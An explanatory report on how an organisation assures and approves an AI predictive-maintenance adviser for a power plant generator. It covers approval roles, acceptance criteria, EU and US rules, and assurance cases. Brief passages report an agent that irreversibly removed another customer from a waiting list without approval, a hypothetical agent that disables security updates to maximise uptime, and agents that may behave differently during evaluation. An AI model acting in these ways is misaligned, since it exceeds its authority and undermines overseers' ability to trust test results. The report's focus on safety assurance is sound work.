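# Safety and security assurance for approving an AI system in critical infrastructure

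## Who approves an AI system, and why is good performance not enough?

Safety and security assurance is the evidence and reasoning an organisation uses to decide whether to run a system whose failure could hurt people or cut off a service. Before an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes live in critical infrastructure such as power, water, transport or communications, a person or board inside the organisation must either accept the risk of running it or refuse. Whoever proposes the system must supply the evidence and reasoning.

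*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes a fictional company that suffers long outages and high repair costs when its industrial generator fails. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. The company considers an AI system, the generator adviser, that would use sensor readings and maintenance records to warn of failures 30 days ahead. To extend the example beyond the guidance, suppose the design team has built the adviser and tested it on several years of records not used in its training. It gave timely warning of nine in ten failures and raised few false alarms. The director with the power to approve the adviser finds no fault in these results but still cannot approve it.

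The records cover one plant's past, so a new type of bearing, a hotter summer or a different pattern of load could take the generator into conditions that the test never covered. CISA warns that models may lose accuracy as such data arrive, an effect called drift. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a plant-monitoring system that people watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity". The director needs to know where that region ends for the adviser, because its boundary sets the operating limits, meaning the inputs, conditions and uses for which the evidence holds.

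No one tampered with the test records, so a good score doesn't show how the AI would perform if an attacker did. The test also left out the staff, who may stop looking for trouble themselves as they come to rely on the AI adviser. CISA expects heavy reliance to erode the manual skills that a plant needs when the AI fails. If an outside company hosts the model and later changes it, the test results are for a model that the plant no longer runs.

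The director also has to ask how the plant would manage with the adviser switched off. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The survey covered whole operations, which are much harder to run by hand than a maintenance schedule. Without the adviser, the plant could probably go back to inspections at fixed dates, provided the company has kept the people who can do them.

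In their fictional assessment, CISA and its partners list only one risk, that a false alarm might lead the company to replace equipment too early. They omit the risk that the adviser gives no warning and the generator breaks. A single accuracy figure can obscure the difference between these errors, even though a false alarm wastes a spare part and a missed failure could injure a worker.

### The parties to the decision

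The critical infrastructure entity is the organisation that runs the service. It is also the operator, because it runs the plant and is responsible for its safety. Within it, the approving authority is the person or board with the power to accept the risk of running a system, and is accountable for doing so. The designer proposes the system and must provide the evidence for it. This may be an in-house team or an integrator, a firm that assembles other companies' products into a working installation. The provider supplies the AI model or the product containing it. Users are the staff who act on the system's outputs or supervise its actions.

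These parties have different knowledge and different stakes. The provider usually knows most about the model and least about the plant. Users have to deal with the system's alarms, and the designer wants it approved. How far the roles overlap depends on how the company obtains the system. CISA distinguishes buying a ready-made system, building one in house and having a vendor adapt an existing product. A company that builds its own adviser can inspect everything, but its designer and provider are then colleagues of the approving authority, which makes independence harder. The key stakeholders in the fictional assessment are the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners, with no provider or approving authority among them.

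### Safety and security

Safety, in this setting, means freedom from unacceptable physical harm to people, property or the environment. Security means keeping information secret (confidentiality), preventing improper changes to information and systems (integrity), and making sure they work when needed (availability). A plant can have one without the other. If the adviser overlooks a cracked part and no attacker has touched the network, only safety has failed. A competitor who copies the generator's data breaches security without hurting anyone.

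With AI, a security failure can lead to a safety failure in a few steps. In a hypothetical case involving the same generator, an attacker steals a contractor's password, reaches the database of sensor readings and replaces the rising vibration values of a worn bearing with normal ones. The adviser processes the false values correctly and issues no warning. The maintenance team stopped its monthly inspections when it began using the adviser and now inspects only after a warning, so it does not inspect the bearing. Three weeks later, the bearing seizes while the generator is running at full speed with people nearby.

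The adviser never controlled the generator. A security assessor who looked at it in isolation might have rated it a minor system because it only reads maintenance data, while a safety assessor might have assumed the readings were accurate. The danger came from the security and safety problems combined, so the approving authority needs evidence on both and an explanation of how they interact. CISA recognises in general terms that an attacker who manipulates an AI system's data, model or software can bypass functional safety measures, which are protections that depend on equipment working correctly. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. An automatic trip with its own sensor would also interrupt this sequence by stopping the generator when vibration passes a fixed limit.

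### Where AI sits in a plant

Information technology (IT) handles a company's information, such as its email, billing and personnel records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical processes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision whose public comment period closed on 30 November, defines OT as programmable equipment that senses or changes its physical surroundings, directly or by managing other devices. Examples include industrial control systems and transportation systems.

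Operational technology (OT) and office networks have different priorities. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes on NIST's guide, lists availability as the usual first concern in OT, whereas an office network might put confidentiality first. In OT, safety may also override a security decision. Engineers often cannot patch old equipment, and the need to respond in real time limits which security controls they can add. Each of these conditions is hard to reconcile with AI products, which tend to need regular updates, plenty of computing power and a steady supply of data.

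Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to describe a plant's layout. It sorts devices and networks into levels, from the machinery up to the head office. The table summarizes the uses of AI that CISA lists for each level, some established and some only potential.

| Level | What it contains | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices such as sensors and actuators | Field devices supply data for training models and for spotting deviations |
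| 1 | Local controllers that regulate a process automatically | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help to keep a known safe state |
| 2 | Control screens and supervisory systems for one process or line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians (databases of past readings) | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to staff |
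| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents support office work; other tools search IT and OT data for threats |

The generator adviser belongs at Level 3 because it works on accumulated readings from the site. If the provider hosts it in the cloud, the readings must leave the company through the business network. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant pushes data outward and the AI system has no persistent connection back in.

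In practice the levels are less separate than in the diagram. Pumps and controllers that once ran in isolation now exchange data with cloud dashboards and vendors' service portals, as Water Online's *ICS Cybersecurity 101* describes for water utilities. Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*. Forescout has an interest in the finding because it sells network security, but an approving authority would still be unwise to accept a diagram as proof that the levels are separate. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition that drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warns of a growing threat because attackers now use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep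 up.

### What each type of AI can do to the plant

A predictive model takes in measurements and produces a number or a category, such as the chance that a generator will fail within 30 days. Its effect on the plant depends on how the output is used. A maintenance planner who reviews the output has a chance to catch an error before it affects the machine, but if a Level 1 controller uses the output to balance loads, an error can reach the equipment before anyone notices.

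Large language models (LLMs) generate text in answer to a prompt, usually with some deliberate randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. They also sometimes make up plausible but false information. An LLM that summarises the adviser's warnings could invent a reading or leave out an important one. The summary could still cause harm only if someone acted on it, but readers may find fluent text harder to doubt than a bare number. CISA and its partners conclude that companies "almost certainly should not" use LLMs to make safety decisions in OT.

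An agent combines a model, often an LLM, with tools, access rights and a goal, and takes actions without continuous human intervention. What it can do to the plant depends largely on its access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance by six national agencies, gives the example of an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they force a restart. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a similar incident that had occurred outside industry, in which an agent carried out its user's request by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this step, and the agent could not undo it.

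Test scores are also less reliable for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents built on LLMs may behave differently during an evaluation. The six agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. NIST seems to expect agents to do more. Sheh and Stanley's list of systems that infrastructure companies may use includes agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously, within tested guardrails. An operator can cite official documents for either approach, but has to decide for itself which tasks count as low-risk.

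Approval therefore has to cover a specific use and set of connections as well as the model. If the company lets the generator adviser issue work orders, or reduce the generator's load when it predicts trouble, the company has a different system to approve, even if the model has not changed.

### Who holds the approving role

The US government defines this role unusually explicitly. The US defence department's role description, *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative*, defines the authorizing official as a senior official or executive who can formally assume responsibility for operating an information system "at an acceptable level of risk". Representatives can do much of the preparation, but only the official may approve the final package and determine that the risk is acceptable. The U.S. Army (2025) likewise lets no other official in the organisation accept security and privacy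 risk. The U.S. Army's *Army Operational Technology Cybersecurity Policy* (2025) also has authorizing officials decide on operational technology and requires them to appoint representatives specifically for it.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a White House budget office memo covering AI across the civilian agencies, requires policies that let agency heads delegate accountability for accepting risk to appropriate officials. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports that the memo classifies safety functions for critical infrastructure as "high-impact" uses.

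Critics say the federal process covers too little and takes too long, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. Pittman and Schaefer (2025), in *Toward a responsible and ethical authorization to operate*, describe the approval it produces, the Authorization to Operate, as centred on security. An official could follow the process faithfully and never ask whether the adviser might miss a failing bearing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the process has been described as slow and duplicative, and quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while critical software fixes waited for approval. That is one person's account, but it is hard to dispute that delay can do harm. *Operation Vulcan Logic*, from the US military's own AI office, CDAO, acknowledges that delay prolongs reliance on older and often less secure systems. Similarly,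 refusing the adviser leaves the company with the breakdowns it has now. Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), all former US officials, reject the common picture of the authorizing official as an obstacle or a bureaucratic formality in *Stewards of Mission Risk*.

Private companies divide the work in other ways. An engineering design authority, the person or group responsible for keeping the plant's design sound, may have to agree to any change that affects the design. A safety committee may review changes that could cause harm, and may have the power to veto them or only to advise. The chief information security officer (CISO) usually judges the risk to networks and data. CISA wants the chief executive, the CISO, cybersecurity teams and experts in OT, IT and AI all involved in governing AI, but lets each company decide who signs the approval.

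Several people can share the review, but dividing the acceptance of risk among them is more dangerous. If the CISO approves the adviser's data connection and the design authority approves the new maintenance schedule, each may assume that the other has dealt with falsified readings. A single director, or a board acting as one body, has to accept all the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the protective measures.

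### Approval, licence and certificate

A licence is a public authority's permission to run a plant or carry on an activity. Nuclear operators generally need one, and may also need the regulator's agreement before making certain changes. Within those limits, the operator makes many decisions about individual systems. It cannot overrule a regulator's refusal, but it can choose not to switch on a system the regulator has agreed to. The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. Following it does not amount to a licence, and existing legal duties still apply.

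A product certificate is a statement by a testing or certification body that a product meets a named standard, such as IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electrical and programmable electronic systems. A certificate can save the designer much work, but it covers the product under stated conditions, and the certifier has normally never seen this plant, its network or its staff. For AI, there may be no suitable certificate. CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT environments. The adviser's provider might well hold a certificate for how it manages information security. The director could count that as evidence about the provider's practices, but would still need to find out how often the adviser misses a failing bearing.

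## How do the needs of operator, user and provider become acceptance criteria?

An acceptance criterion is a testable condition that a system must meet before the approving authority accepts the risk of running it. The designer usually drafts the criteria from what the operator, the users and the provider want. These parties tend to describe what they want with words like "reliable" and "secure", and some of their wishes conflict.

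### What each party needs

The operator needs the service to continue when the AI stops or goes wrong. CISA and its partners advise companies to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI method, and to keep traditional automation or manual control ready to take over. Inspections at fixed intervals can easily replace the generator adviser, but a model that balances loads is harder to remove. Engineers must define a safe state, in which the equipment can stay without hurting anyone, and show that the plant can reach it without the model.

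The operator also needs control of its data. Network diagrams and safety logic remain useful to an attacker for years. Voltage and temperature readings are short-lived by comparison, but a model trained on them may retain traces that stay accessible for much longer. CISA therefore wants operators' contracts to state where their data may go and whether the vendor may train on it. Operators should also ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor, and be able to switch off its AI features.

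Users first need alarms that are worth acting on, because false ones distract them and can lead to further mistakes. They also need outputs they can check. A planner who reads that vibration at one bearing has risen by 40% in three weeks can check the machine with a handheld sensor, but can do little with a bare failure score of 0.83. CISA suggests that operators ask for explanations of this kind, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether current explanation techniques are adequate for OT. Finally, users need the power to override the system. A planner must be free to dismiss a warning that an inspection doesn't confirm, and to stop the generator when the system has given no warning.

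The provider needs its customers to stay within the limits it tested. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of a plant where a vision model monitors an auxiliary building for fire. Someone proposes moving the model to a room full of safety equipment, where conditions may differ from those in its training data. The provider also wants to stop others from copying its model, and it needs a channel for fault reports, since many faults will first appear at a customer's site. The provider should also report problems to its customers, and CISA wants vendors to do so when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice.

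### Where the needs conflict

The sharpest conflict is over when the system should issue a warning. A model of this type typically gives each machine a score and issues a warning when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. Suppose a needless inspection costs $2,000 and an unforeseen breakdown costs $200,000. On cost alone, the company should inspect whenever the chance of a breakdown exceeds 2,000 ÷ 200,000, or 1%. At that setting most warnings would be false, and planners might soon stop reading them. The calculation also leaves out injuries. Whoever chooses the threshold has to weigh missed failures against false alarms, and the approving authority should know who chose it and why.

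The operator and provider also disagree about sharing data. With the plant's readings, the provider can investigate faults faster and retrain the model as the generator ages, but the operator has good reasons to keep them in-house. CISA recommends both updating models with new OT data and controlling what vendors do with that data, which leaves each company to find its own compromise. For instance, the operator could retrain the model on its own premises and send the provider a short extract of readings for each missed failure or false alarm.

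A user's wish for explanations can also conflict with the provider's wish for secrecy. The adviser can satisfy both, because a planner needs to know which sensor changed and by how much, but not how the model works internally. An approving authority might reasonably want to know more.

Stated limits are harder to settle because the provider has an incentive to set them narrowly, so that the operator is responsible for more failures, while an operator that has paid for the adviser will want to use it on every machine it owns. Suppose the provider tested the adviser only at air temperatures below 35°C, and the site is hotter than that for three weeks each summer. The director could still approve the adviser, but the acceptance criteria would have to specify what the maintenance team does during those weeks.

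### The targets in the generator example

The fictional assessment by CISA and its partners sets thresholds and requirements that the technology must meet before a company recommends it. Besides the 30-day warning, the assessment has three success metrics: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a factory measure that combines availability, speed and quality of output. The agencies list safety and security requirements separately. The system must protect the data it collects and log any access or change, data collection must not exceed an 80% bandwidth threshold, and false alarms must be rare, actionable and accompanied by context.

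The success metrics can't serve as conditions for switching the adviser on, since the company can measure them only after months or years of use. Even then they are weak evidence. Suppose the generator breaks down at random twice a year on average. If the adviser had no effect, there would still be at most one breakdown in about four years out of ten, so breakdowns could easily halve in the first year by luck. The 10% target is also ambiguous, because from a starting point of 60% it could mean 66% or 70%.

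An unsafe system could meet the cost target. If the maintenance team cancels its monthly inspections when the adviser goes live, the savings start immediately, however poor the warnings are, and continue until a bearing fails. The director should treat the three metrics as part of the business case and as a reason to review the adviser after a year or two, but shouldn't let good savings make up for a failed safety criterion.

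The business case also needs to compare the adviser with a non-AI alternative. CISA tells companies to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before they turn to AI. The designer could test a fixed-limit vibration alarm on the same records as the adviser. If the alarm catches nearly as many failures with enough notice, the director has little reason to accept the adviser's additional risk.

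### From "rare" to a number

The 80% limit is the only safety or security requirement in the example with a number attached, but it is still ambiguous. It could mean that the adviser's own traffic may fill 80% of a link, or that all traffic together must stay below 80%. A tester also needs to know the averaging period, because a burst that fills the link for two seconds could delay a control message but would hardly show in an hourly average.

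"Rare" needs a number, because one false alarm a month may seem rare to a software engineer and intolerable to the crew that has to open the casing each time. A tester also needs a definition of "erroneous". If the crew replaces a bearing after a warning, the generator keeps running and nobody learns whether the old bearing would have failed, so the criterion has to rest on what the crew finds when it inspects the part. CISA asks operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, because when failures are uncommon, even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms.

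The fictional assessment lists premature replacement as a risk but not missed failures, so the director could approve an adviser that avoids false alarms by never raising an alarm. The only safeguard against this is the requirement for "reliable predictive failure detection", which is as vague as "rare".

A detection rate is the natural criterion for the risk of a missed failure, but the number of past failures limits how precisely it can be measured. If the test records contained 20 failures and the adviser gave timely warning of 18, the observed rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the adviser catches at least 90% of failures, the designer would need records of 29 failures with no misses. One company's generators may not break down that often in decades. Records from other sites could help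 if the machines and their use are similar enough.

The criterion for missed failures therefore needs a second part that doesn't depend on the adviser's accuracy. The designer must show that the generator stops safely when the adviser misses a fault. An automatic trip with its own vibration sensor can stop the generator, and engineers can test the trip in an afternoon by feeding it a false signal. The trip won't save the bearing, but it greatly reduces the chance that a worn part injures someone. It responds only to vibration, so other types of failure may need other protection.

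The table shows the example rewritten along these lines. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real company would derive its own from its machines and its tolerance for risk.

| Subject | Wording or gap in the example | Illustrative acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Detects potential failures 30 days in advance | For each failure type on an agreed list, warnings in the test arrive at least 30 days before the failure. The designer also lists the types that give no such notice. |
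| Data protection | Protects data in transit and at rest, and logs access and changes | A tester without valid credentials cannot read or alter the readings at any point between the sensor database and the adviser, and each attempt appears in the log. |
| Network load | Stays within an 80% bandwidth threshold | Total traffic on every link shared with control equipment stays below 80% of capacity in each second of a seven-day test that includes a restart. |
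| False alarms | Erroneous alarms are rare | Over five years of past records, no generator has more than two false alarms in any 12 months. An alarm is false if the next inspection found no defect and no failure followed within 60 days. |
| Missed failures: detection | Not listed as a risk | The adviser warns of at least 18 of the 20 recorded failures, and an engineer from outside the design team examines every miss. |
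| Missed failures: protection | Not listed as a risk | With the adviser switched off, and again with it reporting a healthy machine, the independent trip stops the generator when vibration passes the fixed limit. |
| Override and fallback | No override or fallback requirement | A planner on any shift can dismiss a warning or order a stop without the provider's help, and the team returns to fixed inspections within one working day. |

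The designer and the director should agree on these figures before the test. A designer who sees the results first may be tempted to set the limit for false alarms just above the number that occurred. The 18-in-20 criterion has this weakness, because in the illustration it matches the result the adviser has already achieved. A fair test would apply the criterion to a new set of records.

### How much evidence is enough?

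If a company required the same evidence for every AI system, it would either overburden its small projects or under-examine its dangerous ones. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest sorting systems by how seriously a failure of the AI would affect safety or security, and by how much the AI does without people. Dividing each property into two levels gives a chart with four regions.

Developers have the most freedom in region one, where failure has little or no effect on safety or security and people make the decisions with the AI's help. The consequences of failure are equally mild in region two, but the AI acts with little supervision, so the operator has to keep it from degrading and control changes to it. In region three, failure could seriously affect safety, but people have time to verify each output before acting on it. The regulators place tools for designing or maintaining safety systems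 there and call for robust verification, because an unnoticed error could do great harm. In region four, the consequences are serious and people have too little time to check the AI's outputs, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to contain its failures. The regulators give the example of AI that tunes control and protection functions.

The regulators' paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and the regulators don't claim that the chart can quantify risk. They expect more scrutiny as the consequences grow but don't say how much evidence each region of the chart requires, so a company has to decide that itself. The table applies the chart to four versions of the generator adviser, with illustrative evidence requirements.

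| Region | Version of the adviser | Evidence the director might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| One: minor consequences, people decide | It ranks maintenance jobs, and monthly inspections continue | Results on past records and ordinary security checks |
| Two: minor consequences, AI acts | It orders spare parts by itself | The same, plus a spending cap, automatic monitoring and a procedure for model changes |
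| Three: serious consequences, people decide | Its warnings replace the monthly inspections | Results for each failure type, a year's trial in which inspections continue, spot checks on machines it calls healthy, and an independent review |
| Four: serious consequences, AI acts | It changes the generator's load | All of the above, plus tests showing that a guard, a separate and simpler mechanism, blocks unsafe commands when engineers make the AI fail on purpose |

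The model could be identical in all four rows. It moves from region one to region three because the maintenance team decides to stop inspecting, which the provider might never hear about. The regulators describe a similar case at a nuclear plant, where an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, each of which can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to respond more often than they should. An assessor who considered only the turbine could easily have put the system in region one.

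The regulators would classify a system by considering whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means. The adviser can miss a fault. The crew can easily check a warning by inspecting the machine, but they can check the absence of a warning only if someone keeps inspecting machines it has not flagged.

A chart with two levels on each side is crude, and designers have a reason to argue for the lower grade. Human approval is the most likely loophole. If a planner approves 60 recommendations in ten minutes, a system graded in region three is operating close to region four. A company that puts the same adviser on 30 generators may also grade each installation as minor, even though one blind spot in the model could affect all of them at once. The regulators raise this kind of common-cause failure for AI installed across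 several reactor sites. Grading the whole fleet together would be safer.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience or similar functions doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and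 safety.

*Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission web page of examples, lists predictive maintenance twice among its out-of-scope cases. The Commission reasons that such a tool is one of several precautions and that the infrastructure can run safely without it. The generator adviser would probably be out of scope on the same grounds, provided the inspections and the automatic trip stay in place. If the maintenance manager drops them, that reasoning no longer applies, and the adviser may well fall under the "failure would endanger" part of the definition even though its software hasn't changed.

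The examples for electricity are hard to tell apart. The Commission counts AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on matters such as load distribution or shutdown. It excludes AI that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check, and AI that warns a control centre of an impending outage. A provider could plausibly describe one product in any of these ways. The page refers readers to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding and date from May, before the definition changed. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A designer who relies on an exemption should write down the facts that support it, so that someone notices when they change.

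For a high-risk system, Articles 9 to 15 of the Act amount to a list of acceptance criteria. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in logging, write instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate for a generator. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the resulting declaration doesn't give the director an independent check.

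The Act calls the operator a deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A utility also takes on the provider's duties if it builds a high-risk system for its own use, or if it buys an ordinary product and gives it a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In the second case, the original provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn the product into a high-risk system. A utility should check for such a clause before buying a maintenance tool that it might later use for shutdown decisions.

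The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, after the European Parliament and Council postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. A system already in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives companies a reason to install early and a perverse incentive to delay major improvements. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, and the Omnibus leaves AI in machinery mostly to the machinery rules. Whatever the adviser's grade, providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems, though they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

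### US grid standards and the NIST profile

Power companies in the United States have to comply with the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards, and violations can cost more than $1 million a day. They cover the cybersecurity of the bulk electric system, which is broadly the high-voltage network and the larger generators connected to it. They have no special category for AI, and the test for any computer system is whether its loss or misuse would harm the grid's equipment within 15 minutes.

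A mistaken 30-day forecast could hardly do that, so the adviser would probably fall outside the core of the standards. A version that changes the load on a large generator would probably be covered. For covered systems, the company must control electronic access, authorise software changes and, in the more important installations, manage the risks from suppliers. Each of these requirements can be used directly as an acceptance criterion, and the company will need records to show an auditor. Even if the adviser itself is exempt, its connection to a protected network may need approval. But the standards set no limit on how often a model may miss a failing bearing.

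Cloud hosting complicates compliance. The US Department of Energy published a cloud security profile for the energy sector on 1 December 2026. According to *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), a guide for grid companies by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the profile is voluntary and mentions the CIP standards only once. A company that follows it still has to work out whether a cloud-hosted adviser complies with the binding rules.

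In April 2026 Sheh and Stanley announced a planned NIST profile that would adapt the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. It would help operators work out their requirements and state them in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. The planned subjects include deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output), graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, with allowance for old equipment and limited staff. The accompanying web page, NIST's *Concept Note*, invited companies to join a mailing list and a discussion group.

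NIST appears to have published no draft of the profile since then, and the framework the profile is based on is changing. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI of every kind. The profile may therefore need to be adapted to the new framework before companies can use it.

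Companies are not waiting for the profile, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that the adoption of AI in US critical infrastructure is happening faster than the ability to guard against its risks is developing. A designer who needs approval this year will have to write the criteria without it, but could use Sheh and Stanley's list of subjects to check for gaps. In the generator example, one gap would be graceful degradation, since CISA's fictional company never specifies what the adviser should do when a sensor fails.

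## How is the evidence tied into one argument?

Suppose the design team sends the director four documents about the generator adviser: accuracy results, a penetration test (in which a hired tester tries to break in), a test of the automatic trip and a supplier's certificate. Even if each is sound, the director can't tell from them whether to approve the adviser. The accuracy results mean little if someone can falsify the readings, and the team that measured accuracy never looked at the network. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes how parts that each passed verification can fail together because their assumptions are incompatible.

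An assurance case ties the evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They point out that aerospace engineers don't call a design safe just because it survived tests such as bird strikes, but also rely on the decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. They criticise a published AI safety case that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, leaving readers to work out why the evidence rules out such attacks.

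### The parts of a case

A case starts with a top claim. "The adviser is safe" is too broad, because no set of tests could cover every version, machine and use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give examples of narrower claims, such as "the system is safe for authorised employees who give it text from internal sources". They also describe claims that a system is safe within its tested limits and stops or hands over to a person when it leaves them.

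Goal structuring notation (GSN) is the most widely used way to draw a case, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). A rectangle contains a goal, GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram contains a strategy, the reasoning that divides a goal into smaller ones. A circle contains a solution, a piece of evidence such as a test report. Black-headed arrows connect each goal to whatever supports it, and white-headed arrows connect it to an assumption or to context such as the operating limits. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. In a finished case, a reader can start at any goal and follow the black-headed arrows down to a circle.

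### A small case for the generator adviser

In this illustrative case, the company wants the adviser's warnings to replace the monthly inspections. The table lists what the diagram would contain.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1, the top claim | Version 2.3 of the adviser is acceptably safe and secure for deciding when to inspect generator A. |
| Context | The air temperature is below 35°C, all sensors work, and the adviser can only send warnings to planners. |
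| Strategy | Argue separately about missed faults and about tampering, then check where the two arguments depend on each other. |
| Goal 2, safety | A developing fault does not injure anyone. |
| Goal 2.1 | The adviser warns of the agreed failure types at least 30 days ahead. Solution: results on a new set of records, with an outside engineer's report on every miss. |
| Goal 2.2 | If no warning comes, the automatic trip stops the generator before a worn part becomes dangerous. Solution: trip tests with the adviser switched off, and with it reporting a healthy machine. |
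| Assumption | Other equipment protects people from failures that do not raise vibration. |
| Goal 3, security | Nobody can falsify the readings or warnings without the staff noticing. |
| Goal 3.1 | An intruder cannot alter readings between the sensor database and the adviser. Solution: a penetration test by someone without valid credentials, and the log of each attempt. |
| Goal 3.2 | The adviser has no route to the generator's controllers. Solution: a review of the firewall rules and a scan from the adviser's server. |

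Laying the case out like this exposes a gap under Goal 2.2. The tests show that the trip works at the fixed vibration limit, but they can't show that the limit is low enough. To show that, the designer needs the manufacturer's calculations of how much vibration the parts can withstand. The context also excludes the three hot weeks of summer, so the director can't use the case to justify relying on the adviser then.

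### An objection that defeats a sub-claim

Engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that weakens or invalidates part of a case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat that claim.

Goal 3.1 has a similar weakness. The tester had no valid credentials, so the test doesn't cover the attacker described earlier, who altered the readings with a contractor's stolen password. The test result is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim. In GSN, this objection is an undercutting defeater. A log showing that someone had already changed readings this way would contradict the claim itself, and the objection would then be a rebuttal.

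This also affects the safety branch. Goal 2.1 relies on accuracy results measured on genuine readings, so it fails when an attacker can supply false ones. Goal 2.2 still holds because the trip has its own sensor.

To answer the objection, the company could remove the contractors' permission to change readings and have the tester try again with a real contractor's login. It could also compare the database automatically with the trip's sensor, then plant a false reading to see whether the staff notice. The comparison could still fail if both sensors depend on the same power supply or calibration, because one fault could make both wrong. An employee with access to both sensors could also defeat it, and the director would have to accept or refuse that residual risk.

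### A method for machine-learning components

Goal 2.1 depends on a machine-learning model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for building an assurance argument for such models. At each stage the team completes a ready-made argument pattern with its own evidence. The stages run alongside development, and a bad result can send the team back to an earlier stage. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a car's vision system that must recognise stop signs.

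Engineers start with scoping, where they decide what the model must do to control the hazards of the whole system. The vision system must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Backup equipment that doesn't use machine learning can reduce what the model has to achieve, as the trip does in the generator case.

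In stage two, the team turns these requirements into measures that a developer can test. Paterson and colleagues use a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, and set a minimum of 0.90. The model also has to reach that score in rain, fog and glare. A combined score can hide a bad result on one requirement, so the team has to show that the threshold satisfies all three. The adviser's designer would do better to set a separate threshold for each failure type.

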